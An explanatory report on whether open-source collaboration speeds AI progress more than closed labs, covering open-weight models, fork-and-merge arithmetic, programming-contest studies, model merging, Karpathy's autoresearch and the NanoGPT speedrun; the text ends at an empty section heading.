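# Does open-source collaboration advance AI faster than closed labs can?

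## What is claimed, and what open and closed mean

AI developers disagree about whether AI advances faster when they share their code and models or when they keep them private. Supporters of sharing claim that it is faster because anyone can copy a shared project, try a change and pass on what works, so many more people look for improvements than any one company could employ. Supporters of closed labs, which keep their strongest models and methods private, reply that these labs can read everything the open side publishes, add their own unpublished work and run the result on far more computing power.

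The usual precedent for the open side is Linux, an operating system that programmers around the world write together in public. Eric Raymond's essay on it, *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (presented in 1997, published as a book in 1999), argued that a loose crowd of contributors could outdo a closed team. Around 2008 a few groups applied the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. One of them built OpenCog, a shared software platform. *Project details for OpenCog* (2009), by a developer who posted as ferrouswheel, gave its long-term goal as "acceleration of the development of beneficial AGI". *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, asked whether openness speeds up AI and gave a hedged answer, partly because openness may weaken the incentive to invest.

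In early April 2023 a memo circulated inside Google with the warning that open developers were overtaking both Google and OpenAI. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked text on 4 May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, with a note that they disagreed with it. Fortune (2023) named the memo's author as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher then working outside the large labs, suggested in an interview on the No Priors podcast (*Andrej Karpathy on Code Agents, AutoResearch, and the Loopy Era of AI*, 2026) that a swarm of AI agents on the internet could improve language models and might even "run circles around" the leading labs.

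### What a developer can share

Source code is the text that programmers write and a computer executes. Someone who has the code of an ordinary program needs little else to see how it works, change it and run the changed version on a cheap machine. Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, change and redistribute under its licence. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) explains that the definition dates from 1998 and that a licence must meet ten criteria to qualify, one of which is that it may not discriminate between groups of users or fields of use. PyTorch, a library that many researchers use to build and train AI models, is open-source software in this sense.

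An AI model has more parts than a program, and a developer can publish any of them and withhold the rest. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The training data is the text, images or other material the model learns from. The training code runs that material through the model and gradually adjusts the weights to make the model better at its training task. The inference code, which is separate and much simpler, loads the finished weights and runs the model.

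The leak of Meta's language model LLaMA in 2023 showed why access to a model's weights matters. In February, Meta published the model's code but gave the weights only to researchers it approved. About a week later, someone leaked the weights. Before the leak, an outsider who wanted to use LLaMA would have needed the data and computing power to train it again. Seger and colleagues estimated that the computing to train a leading model of that time cost $10 million to $100 million. After the leak, people could run LLaMA at home with the inference code Meta had already published.

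An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download, often without the training data or code. Meta's Llama family is still the standard example, and Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) use it in *Position* to argue that most of what people call open-source AI is really open-weight AI. One difference between the two is the licence. Meta described Llama 2, released in July 2023, as open source, but its licence bars companies with more than 700 million monthly users from using the model commercially and bars everyone from training other language models on its outputs. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the 1998 definition of open source, objected to the label.

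Open-weight models differ from open-source software more in what developers release than in the licence. Tan and colleagues write that source code used to mean the complete blueprint, whereas open weights are "only the finished artifact". Someone who downloads the weights can run the model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. But they cannot find out which choice of data or training method made the model good, or repeat the training with one of those choices changed.

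In principle, a programmer can retrain a fully open model, because its developer publishes the weights, training data, training code and documentation. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI does this with its OLMo models, which Tan and colleagues list alongside the earlier Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI and a newer project called Marin. A programmer can take part in a conventional open-source project with an ordinary computer, and the main thing that could stop her is the law. With a large model, she may have every file and permission and still be unable to pay for the training run. Small models are more affordable to train, and much of the case for open development rests on what people can learn from them.

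Openness comes in kinds and degrees. Bostrom called it "not a binary variable, but a vector with multiple dimensions", and pointed out that even a very open lab could go further by putting webcams and microphones in its offices. His definition covers the prompt release of source code and the free publication of algorithms and ideas. It does not mention model weights, which people now argue about most often. Closed labs are also partly open. Bostrom observed in 2017 that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work in public, and that all four companies had released machine-learning software under open licences. A lab can do all of this and still count as closed if it keeps its strongest models to itself.

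### Fork and merge

A fork is a copy of a project that others develop separately from the original. Merging means bringing a change made in a fork back into the shared version.

Suppose a public project trains a small language model, and the current version has an error of 3.30 on text it was not trained on. Ana and Ben each fork the project. Ben shuffles the training text in a new way, gets 3.35 and deletes his fork, which leaves the shared version unchanged. Ana changes how far the weights move at each training step and gets the error down to 3.27. She sends her edit to the project's maintainers. It is now a candidate change, which means a proposed edit to shared code that somebody claims will improve a stated measure. The maintainers run it themselves, also get 3.27, and merge it. When Chen forks the project the next morning, he starts from 3.27, although he has never heard of Ana.

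Closed labs could use this routine too. Karpathy, talking to No Priors, imagined them working in much the same way, with automated workers trying ideas from a queue and putting whatever works on a side copy of the code, and a few people occasionally merging that copy into the main version. Openness changes who may take part. It also leaves everyone free to keep their improvements to themselves. Under many open-source licences, a company can fork Ana's project, improve it and never send anything back.

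Ana can fork the whole training recipe if a model is fully open. If it is only open-weight, she can fork just the trained weights, and there is no shared training code to which she could add a discovery about how to train the next model from scratch.

### Three questions that people run together

"Openness is faster" can mean several things, and people often offer evidence for one of them as though it settled another.

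The claim can mean that openness speeds up the whole field, including both open and closed developers. This is the question Bostrom asked. Answering it requires comparing the world as it is with one in which developers share less, and ranking models doesn't provide that comparison. If closed labs draw most of the benefit from published research, openness might be speeding up AI a great deal even if every leading model is closed.

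The claim can also mean that open work improves faster than closed work. The comparison is then between two groups of developers in the same world, based on how much capability each group gains per unit of time.

Sometimes the argument is only about who is ahead at a given date, meaning the level each group has reached. Sernau distinguished level from rate of progress. He granted that Google's models "still hold a slight edge in terms of quality" but argued that the gap was closing very quickly. His two claims are consistent, because closed models can be better at a given date while open models are improving faster.

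The following figures are invented, but they show why a level tells us so little about a rate.

| Capability score | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 |
| Follower | 80 | 90 | 100 | 110 |

Both developers gain 10 points a year, so their rates are equal. The follower is 20 points behind in every column and will stay 20 points behind if nothing changes. Its lag is the time between the leader's reaching a level and the follower's reaching it. Here the lag is two years, because the leader had 100 points in year 0 and the follower gets there in year 2. If the follower instead gains 12 points a year from year 0, it improves faster than the leader but needs ten years to draw level (20 points at 2 points a year). In year 5 it still trails, with 140 points to the leader's 150.

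Lag can also mislead when both developers speed up. If both double their pace to 20 points a year, the gap is still 20 points, but the follower now covers it in one year instead of two. The lag has halved, although the follower has gained nothing on the leader. People usually quote lag. Karpathy, for instance, told No Priors that his rough impression was that open models had once trailed closed ones by about eighteen months and now trailed by perhaps six to eight. Even if those numbers are right, they could mean that open developers are improving faster than closed ones, that everybody has sped up, or both.

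Even an accurately measured rate does not show where the gains came from. If the follower improves by 10 points a year by training its models on the leader's outputs, a practice called distillation, it can keep pace only while there is a leader to copy. Its rate would then be a poor guide to what open developers could do on their own.

### Two asymmetries

Both sides also appeal to an asymmetry in the way people evaluate shared code. They have different asymmetries in mind.

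The open side claims that checking a change takes less work than finding it, which this report calls the checking asymmetry. Ana may have tried a hundred edits before she found one that worked, but the maintainers had to test only that one. In Karpathy's version, someone tries 10,000 ideas and a checker runs only the best one. If he is right, a project can accept help from strangers it has no reason to trust, because it can test their changes itself.

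The closed side points to one-way access, meaning that closed labs can inspect and test open work but outsiders cannot do the same with closed work. A closed lab can download Ana's project, read her edit and try it on its own models. Ana cannot do this with the lab's work, and she may never learn whether it used her idea. Outsiders can still question many closed models and grade the answers, because the labs sell access over the internet. Ideas also get out when staff move, as both Bostrom and Sernau noted. But nobody outside can change a line of a closed lab's training code and see what happens, and fork and merge depend on that kind of test.

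The checking asymmetry is also what makes one-way access valuable, so the two can't simply be counted as one advantage for each side. If testing a published improvement took as much work as discovering it, a closed lab would save little by reading what others publish. Because testing is much easier, the lab can let outsiders run the 9,999 failures and then run a single test itself. A lab can also do the search itself. Karpathy's experiment had AI agents edit a training program of just 630 lines, and Fortune (2026) quotes his prediction that "All LLM frontier labs will do this", on far larger and more complex code. Easy checking therefore helps whoever can run a large search, and it helps a closed lab in a second way if the lab picks up what the open side finds. How much closed labs pick up in practice, and how much of their own work reaches the open side, are questions of fact that the definitions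 cannot settle.

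## How forking and merging speed up development

Forking and merging speed up a project by letting many people look for improvements at once and by letting each new attempt start from the best version so far. The second effect seems to matter more, judging by simple arithmetic, although advocates of open development tend to stress the number of people involved.

### What an extra try is worth

Suppose everyone who forks the shared language model from Ana's project, with its error of 3.30, tries one edit. Some edits help and others hurt. Suppose the resulting changes in error follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 0.02.

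If one edit has probability p of falling short of some level, then n independent edits all fall short with probability pⁿ. Applying this to every possible level gives the expected best result. If results follow a bell curve, the best of 10 tries is about 1.5 standard deviations better than the average, the best of 100 about 2.5 and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. In Ana's project, ten people would get the error down to about 3.27, a hundred to 3.25 and a thousand to 3.235. So the first ten people lower the error by 0.03, and the last nine hundred lower it by only another 0.015. The gains shrink because a bell curve has few results far from its average. If a few ideas are worth vastly more than the rest, as may well be true in research, extra tries lose their value more slowly.

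Suppose people make the same thousand tries in ten rounds of a hundred, and the maintainers merge the best edit after each round. Each round adds about 2.5 standard deviations to the earlier gains, so ten rounds gain about 25 and reduce the error to about 2.80. A thousand tries made all at once gain only 3.2. This estimate for ten rounds is too optimistic because projects run out of easy improvements. But even if the spread of results halved after every merge, ten rounds would still gain about 5 standard deviations.

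The benefit of a larger crowd depends on how rare good edits are. The last column of the table assumes that the average edit makes the model worse by two standard deviations, as untested changes to a well-tuned program probably do. The maintainers merge an edit only if it improves on the current version.

| People, each trying one edit per round | Gain over ten rounds if the average edit does nothing | Gain over ten rounds if the average edit does harm |
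|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 25 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 12 |

(Gains are in standard deviations.)

If the average edit neither helps nor harms the project, a thousand people improve it only about twice as fast as ten people who merge equally often. If the average edit does harm, the thousand improve it about fifteen times as fast, because a team of ten usually finds nothing worth merging. A large group therefore has the greatest advantage over a small one when improvements have become hard to find.

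The table leaves out the resources needed to test those edits. The table also applies to a closed lab that merges its employees' work just as often, so openness adds to the gain only by bringing in more people or more varied ideas.

### Brooks's law and Raymond's answer

The account so far leaves out the work of organising extra people. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, thought managers made the same mistake. His book *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) contains the rule that "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." According to Wikipedia's *Brooks's law*, he called the rule an "outrageous oversimplification", and one of his reasons for it was that newcomers need time to learn the project before they become useful. In a passage quoted in Effectiviology's *Brooks’ Law*, he also took into account the need to divide up the work again and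 do extra testing, and concluded that a late team of three would do better to stay at three and move the deadline.

Programmers usually remember Brooks's Law as a claim about communication. According to the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, the benefit of splitting work among N programmers grows in proportion to N, while the effort of coordinating and merging it grows in proportion to N². The square comes from the number of pairs, which is 45 for ten people and 499,500 for a thousand. If each person adds one unit of work and each pair loses a hundredth of a unit to meetings and misunderstandings, a hundred people produce about 50 units in total, and two hundred produce 1.

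This reasoning implies that Linux should have failed. Raymond wrote in *Beyond Brooks's Law* that a project with thousands of contributors "ought to be a flaky, unstable mess". He spent three years taking part in the Linux community before he had a theory of why it wasn't. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* presents that theory, summed up as "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Its chapter *Release Early, Release Often* explains how this could be compatible with Brooks's Law. People who hunt for bugs have to talk to a coordinating developer, but they hardly need to talk to one another. A thousand of them therefore need a thousand lines of communication instead of about half a million. If each line takes a hundredth of a unit, coordination takes 10 units instead of 4,995.

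Raymond wrote that people wasting time on the same bug almost never seemed to be a problem in Linux, partly because frequent releases spread each fix before many others had started looking for it. This is another reason for a project to keep each round of forking and merging short.

Raymond's argument is strongest for debugging, the work he was describing. Someone who finds a bug can usually report or fix it without asking what anybody else is doing. Someone who wants to redesign the way a program uses memory has to coordinate with everyone who works on the parts that depend on it, which brings back the communication between pairs of developers that Brooks described. Even for bugs, the slogan is too optimistic. The coordinating developer still has to deal with a thousand people, and the crowd can miss things. University course notes on the essay, also titled *The Cathedral and The Bazaar*,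 say "Life hasn't always worked out that way" about the hope that a crowd will notice every security hole.

Which of the two men is right about a given project depends mostly on whether a contributor can do useful work without consulting the others. Ana could, because she only had to change one setting, run the training program and send in the result.

### Why modules help

Programmers can make a project more like the one Raymond described by dividing it into modules. A module is a part that somebody can rewrite without knowing how the other parts work inside, as long as the new version accepts the same inputs and returns the same kinds of output. Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark made the classic economic case for modular design in *Design Rules* (2000). People can experiment on each module separately and keep the best version of each, whereas in a tightly connected design they have to accept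 or reject a new version as a whole, and may lose an excellent new part because it came with a bad one.

Modules also make parallel search more productive. If a hundred people submit competing edits to the same part, the maintainers can pick only one, and the best of the hundred improves the part by about 2.5 standard deviations. If the edits affect separate modules and their effects simply add up, the maintainers can merge every edit that helps. About fifty do, by an average of 0.8 standard deviations each, for a total gain of about 40. Returns therefore diminish much less as the number of contributors grows.

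However, the effects of separate changes often don't add up, which is a particular problem for AI. The code that trains a language model can be divided into separate files even when the settings in those files affect one another. Ana changed how far the weights move at each training step. Suppose Chen changes how much text the model sees between steps. Their edits merge without conflict because they are in different files. But the best step size depends on the amount of text, so the merged program may do worse than either Ana's or Chen's version, and someone has to train the model again to find out.

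### Contests in which everyone could copy

MathWorks, which makes the MATLAB programming language, ran programming contests that closely resembled the fork-and-merge loop. *In Praise of Tweaking* (Gulley, 2016), first published in 2004 while Gulley worked at the company, describes the first eight. Each lasted about a week and set a problem too hard to solve perfectly in that time, such as finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities. A computer ran each entry on test cases the entrants had never seen and scored it on the quality of its solution, with a penalty for running slowly.

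Unusually, the code then went up on a public page with its score, and anyone could edit it and resubmit it under their own name. Gulley gave the example of an entrant who notices that the leading program writes out the numbers from 1 to 10 one at a time, and replaces them with a MATLAB shorthand that runs much faster. That one change might move the entrant into first place, even if they don't understand the rest of the program. Gulley called such small changes tweaks, and entirely new approaches leaps. Contestants complained about tweaking more than anything else, but it also kept them coming back.

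In *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (2018), Miu, Gulley and colleagues analysed 47,967 entries to 19 of these contests between 1998 and 2012 to learn how human groups build on earlier knowledge. A contest drew about 120 people on average, and 1,964 different people took part in total, according to *Flexible learning* (2021), a follow-up on the same contests. By the end of a contest, the best entry scored on average 40 times better than the first.

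Only about 6% of entries beat the leader at the time, even though half of all entries were nearly identical to it. Tweaks outnumbered leaps by about two or three to one among all entries, and by 16 to 1 among those that took the lead.

Leaps were riskier, but those that took the lead improved the score by roughly ten times as much as successful tweaks did. Multiplying the averages (16 tweaks at one unit each against one leap at ten) suggests that tweaks produced somewhat more than half of the total improvement. Individual gains varied enormously, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that neither tweaks nor leaps would have achieved much alone.

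The contests also show how code accumulates. Ninety percent of entries drew on five or fewer recent programs, but those programs contained lines from older ones, which contained lines from still older ones. Miu and colleagues traced each line to the entry that introduced it and found that the average entry combined code from 49 earlier entries. Entries that took the lead contained code from about 19 people, most of whom the final author had probably never thought about.

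But the entries grew more alike as each contest went on, because nearly everybody was working on the leading one. Miu and colleagues warn that a group working this way may settle on a solution that isn't the best available. By the second or third day, dozens of people have refined the leading entry, so a promising but still-rough new approach will usually lose to it. People then ignore the new approach and never find out how good it could have become.

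No closed team worked on the same problems, so the contests can't show that copying beats secrecy. From 2004 onwards, each contest began with a day when entrants couldn't see each other's code. This might have made a useful comparison, but Miu and colleagues left the early phases out of their analysis of scores. The entrants were also unusually keen. They competed for reputation and perhaps a T-shirt, and one told Gulley that although he had three children, "my full time job was working on the contest". Gulley thought large cash prizes would spoil this, because money easily damages an enterprise held together by reputation.

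### Sharing during the work or only at the end

Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, ran an experiment with cash prizes and a comparison group. They recruited 733 members of TopCoder, a website that hosts programming contests, and randomly divided them into three groups of 244 or 245, matched for skill. Participants in all three groups had two weeks to work on a problem from Harvard Medical School, which was to write a program that identified, as quickly and accurately as possible, the gene segments that each of 100,000 genetic sequences came from.

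In the first group, nobody could see anyone else's code until the two weeks were over. In the second, members could see and reuse one another's programs as soon as they were submitted. The third group kept its code private for the first week and shared everything in the second. Everybody could see the scores and rankings throughout.

Each group had $1,000 in prize money per week. Where code was private, all of it went to the five best entries. In the group that shared code from the start, half went to the five best entries and half to the people whose earlier code the winners said they had used.

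| | Shared only at the end | Shared from the second week | Shared throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted anything | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Programs per active person | 6.9 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |

People did less when they had to share. Fewer took part, and those who did submitted less than half as many programs each. They also reported working fewer hours, 10.0 on average compared with 14.1 in the private group, although only 60% answered that question. Boudreau and Lakhani attribute this mainly to weaker incentives, since anyone who had a good idea was handing it to competitors. But they also note that copying saves work, and that some people may have held a program back until the last moment to keep others from seeing it.

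The sharing group also tried fewer approaches than the private group, 19 compared with 27. Three experts checked which of ten basic techniques each program used and counted each combination as a different approach. Sharing everything also concentrated people on a few approaches that were already doing well, much as it did in the MATLAB contests.

Even so, the sharing group produced the best program, with less than a third as many submissions as the private group. Thirty of its 33 active participants looked at other people's code, and they opened about 34 programs each. They wasted little effort on approaches others had already shown to be poor. However, the median score was slightly lower than in the private group, and the gains went to people near the top.

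The best score is the least certain of these results because each set of rules was tested on only one group. One brilliant programmer who happened to be in the sharing group could have raised everyone's scores. Boudreau and Lakhani caution against generalising from the better score and regard the trade-off between effort and reuse as the real finding. The group with one private week came out in between on effort, variety and best score, which makes a fluke less likely but doesn't rule it out. The most popular approaches in this contest turned out to be good, but on a problem where the best approach looks bad at first, a group that converges early could get stuck.

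The experiment supports sharing over working alone, but it doesn't show how much more developers gain by sharing with the whole world instead of only with colleagues. Members of the private group worked alone, whereas employees of a closed lab can read one another's code, so the experiment doesn't compare open developers with closed labs. A lab that hired the 33 people in the sharing group and let them work together privately would get the reuse as well, and could pay them salaries instead of relying on a small chance of a prize.

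### How people actually work on open models

All this evidence concerns ordinary programs, which people can read, edit and run in seconds or minutes. Ye and Zhou (2026), in *From OSS to Open Source AI*, looked at whether people develop open AI models the same way. They compared about 1.4 million software projects on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, with about 1.4 million models on the Hugging Face Hub, the main site where developers publish model weights.

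The software projects had received far more commits (saved changes to a project's files), averaging 1,464 each, compared with 11 for each model. A few giant projects inflate these averages. The medians are much closer, at 24 and 2, so the typical software project had received about twelve times as many commits as the typical model. Ye and Zhou stress the averages, which differ more than a hundredfold.

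Outsiders also contributed very little to the models. Ye and Zhou found that 80% of the people who had committed changes to an organisation's published models belonged to that organisation, 19% worked for Hugging Face, and about 1% were outsiders. For software, they cite earlier research by Dias and colleagues, who found that outsiders had made 57% of the commits even in company-owned projects. The 1% is a share of people and the 57% is a share of commits, so they are not strictly comparable, but the gap is too large for this to explain it.

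Most of the people who discussed the models were outsiders. Only 9% belonged to the organisation that had published the model. Their discussions differed from those in the software projects, where 43% were bug reports and 28% were suggestions for improvement. For the models, 40% were questions about how to use them and 22% were reports on how well they performed. Ye and Zhou conclude that people who use open software often help to improve it, while people who use an open model tend to adapt it to their own purposes and leave the original unchanged.

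Developers often use a Hugging Face repository only to publish a finished model, and the training code may be on GitHub, where it would count as software. The comparison is therefore better evidence about cooperation on model weights than about cooperation on AI in general. It is fairly clear that people fork weights constantly and almost never merge anything back.

### Why two fine-tuned models don't merge like two edits

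Code is easy to merge because it is text. Suppose Ana has changed line 12 of a program and Ben has changed line 40. The merging software compares both copies with the version they started from and keeps both changes, because they are in different places. If Ana and Ben have both changed line 12, the software stops and leaves the choice to a person, who can read the two lines and see what each programmer was trying to do.

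Fine-tuning doesn't leave this kind of record. When Ana fine-tunes a model on legal documents and Ben fine-tunes his copy on medical ones, each typically makes small changes to a large share of the model's billions of weights. Both have changed the same weights, and nobody can look at a single weight and say what it is for. One developer Ye and Zhou interviewed called the weights "a black box". Another pointed out that a project can't assign separate layers of a model to separate teams, as it could with the modules of a program.

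Averaging the two sets of weights, the obvious solution, usually produces nonsense when developers have trained the models separately. For example, a model with only two weights might multiply its input by both of them. Weights of 2 and 3 multiply any input by 6, and so do weights of −2 and −3, but averaging the two sets gives weights of 0 and 0, which turn every input into 0. Large models have an enormous number of equivalent arrangements like these, and two separately trained models will almost certainly have ended up with different ones.

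Copies of the same model are better candidates for merging because their weights start in the same arrangement. If the changes to each copy are small, their combined effect is close to the sum of their separate effects, but large changes interfere with each other. Suppose Ana and Ben both start with weights of 2 and 3, which are multiplied to give an output of 6. Ana raises the first weight to 2.1, which increases the output by 0.3, and Ben raises the second to 3.1, which increases it by 0.2. A model with both changes gives 6.51, a gain of 0.51, compared with 0.5 for the sum of the separate gains. If Ana had instead raised the first weight to 4 and Ben had raised the second to 6, each change alone would have added 6, but both together would have added 18 rather than 12.

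In *Model soups* (2022), Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned an image-recognition model many times with different settings and averaged the resulting weights. In their most reliable version, they added the fine-tuned copies one by one and kept each only if it improved the average's performance on a set of test images. The final model was more accurate than the best single copy and no slower to run. The procedure resembles how maintainers handle candidate changes, except that nobody needs to understand the changes.

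Another method is to leave the model's weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works alongside them. Ana can publish her legal adapter and Ben his medical one, and anyone can download the base model and add whichever they need. Ye and Zhou describe adapters and merging as "pseudo-modularity". Both methods let people who can't afford to train a large model contribute something that others can combine.

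People mostly combine specialised skills this way. Merging can give one model some of the legal skill from Ana's copy and some of the medical skill from Ben's, but both copies are still built on the same base model. When that model's developer trains a successor from scratch, the merged weights are of little use. The successor may have a different size and structure, and even if it doesn't, its weights will be arranged differently. Ana and Ben then have to fine-tune again, whereas a good edit to ordinary software stays in the program until somebody replaces it.

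### What people can build together

Much of what goes into a model is easier to share than its weights. For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), Linåker, Osborne and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects, which ranged from volunteer groups to large technology companies. They found that people cooperate on data, software, model evaluation, computing power and the surrounding community, as well as on the models themselves. A small, selected group usually does the early work, and a much wider range of people joins after the release.

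That timing limits how much outsiders can speed up the development of a base model, because by the time most of them arrive, the developer has already made the choices that determined how good it is. Linåker and colleagues note that most open language models are developed first and released afterwards. They also cite research on the Hugging Face Hub that found users to be "nomadic", crowding around a new model when it comes out and soon moving on to the next. A project that loses its contributors every few months can't accumulate improvements the way Linux has.

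Some projects have let outsiders in from the start. The BigScience Workshop brought together more than 1,000 people from 250 organisations to develop the language model BLOOM, which they trained on a supercomputer with support from the French government. Marin uses ordinary open-source tools. Anyone can follow its experiments on GitHub as they run, and contributors propose changes to the training code for others to review.

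In such a project, people fork and merge the recipe (the training code, settings and choice of data), and a good change can help every later model. But the recipe improves only as fast as contributors can find out which changes work. Entrants in the MATLAB contests found out almost immediately and could try again the same afternoon. A project that can afford only one full-size training run a year can test changes at full size only once a year, however many people contribute.

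## Why an improvement is cheaper to check than to find

Karpathy's argument for open AI research depends on the idea that a good edit to a model's training code takes a lot of work to find but little to test. If he is right, an open project itself has to pay for only a small part of the testing.

### Karpathy's argument

Karpathy told No Priors in March 2026 that a project could have a large pool of strangers search for improvements with their AI agents, and a small trusted pool rerun whatever the strangers sent in.

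He compared this to a blockchain, the kind of public ledger behind Bitcoin, where computers do a great deal of work to add an entry that others can check almost instantly. Edits to the code would take the place of ledger entries, and failed experiments the place of the work. He also cited as a precedent Folding@home, whose volunteers lend their computers to the study of proteins. He said a low-energy shape for a protein is very hard to find, but anyone who is given one can easily confirm its energy. He said the labs have a huge amount of computing power they can trust, and easy checking would make the huge amount of untrusted computing power elsewhere usable too.

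If each test is a five-minute training run, testing 10,000 ideas takes 50,000 minutes, or about 833 hours, on one machine. Running the best idea ten more times takes 50 minutes. The search therefore takes 1,000 times as much machine time as the check. Ten thousand volunteers, each with a suitable machine, could split the search and finish it in five minutes.

The ratio of search runs to checking runs depends on how rare good ideas are. If one idea in ten worked, a searcher would need about ten runs to find one, and the maintainers would use just as many if they repeated it ten times to check it. Checking with fewer runs than the search took therefore helps a project most when it has run out of easy improvements, which is also when a large crowd has the greatest advantage over a small team.

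Karpathy also said the method works only where there is an objective measure that is easy to compute: "If you can't evaluate, then you can't auto-research it". It is a perfect fit for code that makes a chip do the same calculation faster, but not for jokes. He pointed out that models able to work for hours on a programming task still tell the same joke about atoms that they told years ago. The maintainers would also be running code from strangers, which he called "very sketchy".

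### Autoresearch

In the same month, Karpathy published autoresearch, a small program that automates the search. A person writes instructions in plain English, and an AI agent then repeats these steps:

1. It edits the file that contains the model and its training code. It may change anything there, including the model's structure.
2. It trains the model for exactly five minutes.
3. It measures the model's error on validation text, which the model hasn't trained on, using a second file that it may not edit.
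4. If the error has fallen, it saves the edit on a side copy of the code and builds on it. Otherwise it discards the edit.

The measure is bits per byte, roughly the amount of information someone would need to reconstruct each byte of the text using the model's predictions. It doesn't depend on how a model divides text into words and fragments, so the agent can't improve the score just by changing the division. Garry's List, a website that quotes Karpathy's launch post, calls the fixed time limit the clever part of the design because it makes every kind of edit comparable. A change that makes the model learn more from each step but slows every step down improves the score only if the extra learning outweighs the loss from running fewer steps.

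However, volunteers in a swarm couldn't directly compare scores from different machines, because a fast chip gets through more training within the five-minute limit than a slow one. An edit that helps on one machine also may not help on another. The trusted pool would therefore have to rerun everything on one kind of machine.

Karpathy thought he had already tuned his code fairly well by hand. He told No Priors that after one night, the agent had found that he had forgotten to apply weight decay (a slight pull towards zero) to one group of weights, and that some of his optimizer settings were off. He then left it running for about two days, and reported on X that it tried about 700 edits and kept about 20. That is about 3%, half the share of entries that took the lead in the MATLAB contests.

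Karpathy tested the 20 edits on the "time to GPT-2" record. GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI trained in 2019 for about $43,000. The record is the shortest time nanochat, Karpathy's public project for training small chat models, has taken to train a model that matches GPT-2's score on 22 tests, using one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. In January 2026, before autoresearch, this took 3.04 hours and cost about $73, according to a post by Karpathy that Willison (2026) quotes. Further work had reduced the time to 2.02 hours by March, and the agent's edits reduced it by about another 11%, to 1.80 hours.

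One agent on Karpathy's own machine achieved this. The version involving untrusted strangers was still a side project at the time of the interview, and he said none of his designs for it was as simple as he wanted. Several groups have since run agents on public training code, many of them on a project that people had been improving by hand for nearly two years.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

That project is the NanoGPT speedrun. Jordan (2024), in *Modded-NanoGPT*, invited people to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on a set of web pages as fast as possible, using eight H100 chips. At that loss, the model typically gives the correct next token (a word or fragment of a word) a probability of about 1 in 27. The starting point was a model with 124 million weights, which Karpathy's earlier code took 45 minutes to train.

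Contributors may change almost anything except the text. Because the result varies from run to run, they must send the logs of enough runs to show with p < 0.01 that the average loss is no higher than 3.28. This means that if the true average were above 3.28, logs as good as theirs would turn up less than one time in a hundred. Jordan publishes each new record with its code, and the next contributor starts from that code.

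| Date | Record in minutes | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 | Karpathy's original code |
| October 2024 | 24.9 | New optimizer, Muon |
| November 2024 | 5.03 | Faster code for attention, the part of the model that relates words to one another |
| January 2025 | 2.99 | Several small changes by six people |
| Autumn 2025 | 2.33 | Many small changes |
| March 2026 | 1.43 | Many small changes |

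The NanoGPT speedrun record barely moved in the first half of 2025 and then fell by another 20% in three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026. Together, these records made training 31 times faster, so the average record cut the time by only about 4%.

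METR also asked where the ideas came from. Techniques that contributors took nearly unchanged from a paper or software library made training 6.7 times faster. Adapted ideas contributed a factor of 3.0 and ideas invented in the speedrun a factor of 1.6, and the three factors multiply to give the total speedup. The speedrun has mostly been an efficient way to find out which published ideas work, and some of those came from large companies. One trick, for example, follows Google's Gemma 2. But invention became more common as fewer ready-made ideas were left to try. Only one of the first 20 records relied on an invention, compared with a third of those after January 2025.

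Other researchers have copied the format. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* describes a contest to train a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The contest requires only a single, cheaper chip, and contributors have cut the training time from 74 minutes to less than one minute.

### Muon

The one early invention was Muon, an optimizer and the speedrun's best-known product. An optimizer is the rule for changing a model's weights after each batch of text. In most layers, the weights form a grid of numbers, or matrix, and so do the changes to them. Each matrix of changes combines many directions, some much stronger than others. Muon brings them all to roughly the same strength, so that the weak directions also influence what the model learns.

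In mathematical terms, it takes a matrix of changes G = USVᵀ, where the diagonal of S lists the strengths, and replaces it with an approximation of UVᵀ, in which every strength is 1. Computing this exactly would take too long. Muon instead scales the matrix so that no strength exceeds 1 and then applies a formula five times, whose effect on each strength s is

s → 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

A strength of 0.5 ends up at about 0.77 and a strength of 0.1 at about 0.71, so a fivefold difference almost disappears. The formula only multiplies and adds matrices, which AI chips do very quickly. Jordan estimated that the usual optimizer, Adam, needed about 1.5 times as much text as Muon to learn the same amount, and that Muon made training less than 2% slower.

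Muon also shows how ideas travel between open projects. Jordan had worked out many of its details in an earlier speedrun on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. Bernstein sent him a draft paper by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, which gave him the idea of using this kind of formula, and Jordan and Bernstein share the credit for the record. Muon cut the time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. Since then, anyone with a better optimizer could have taken the record by swapping it in, but contributors have mostly refined Muon instead.

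### What searching and checking cost in practice

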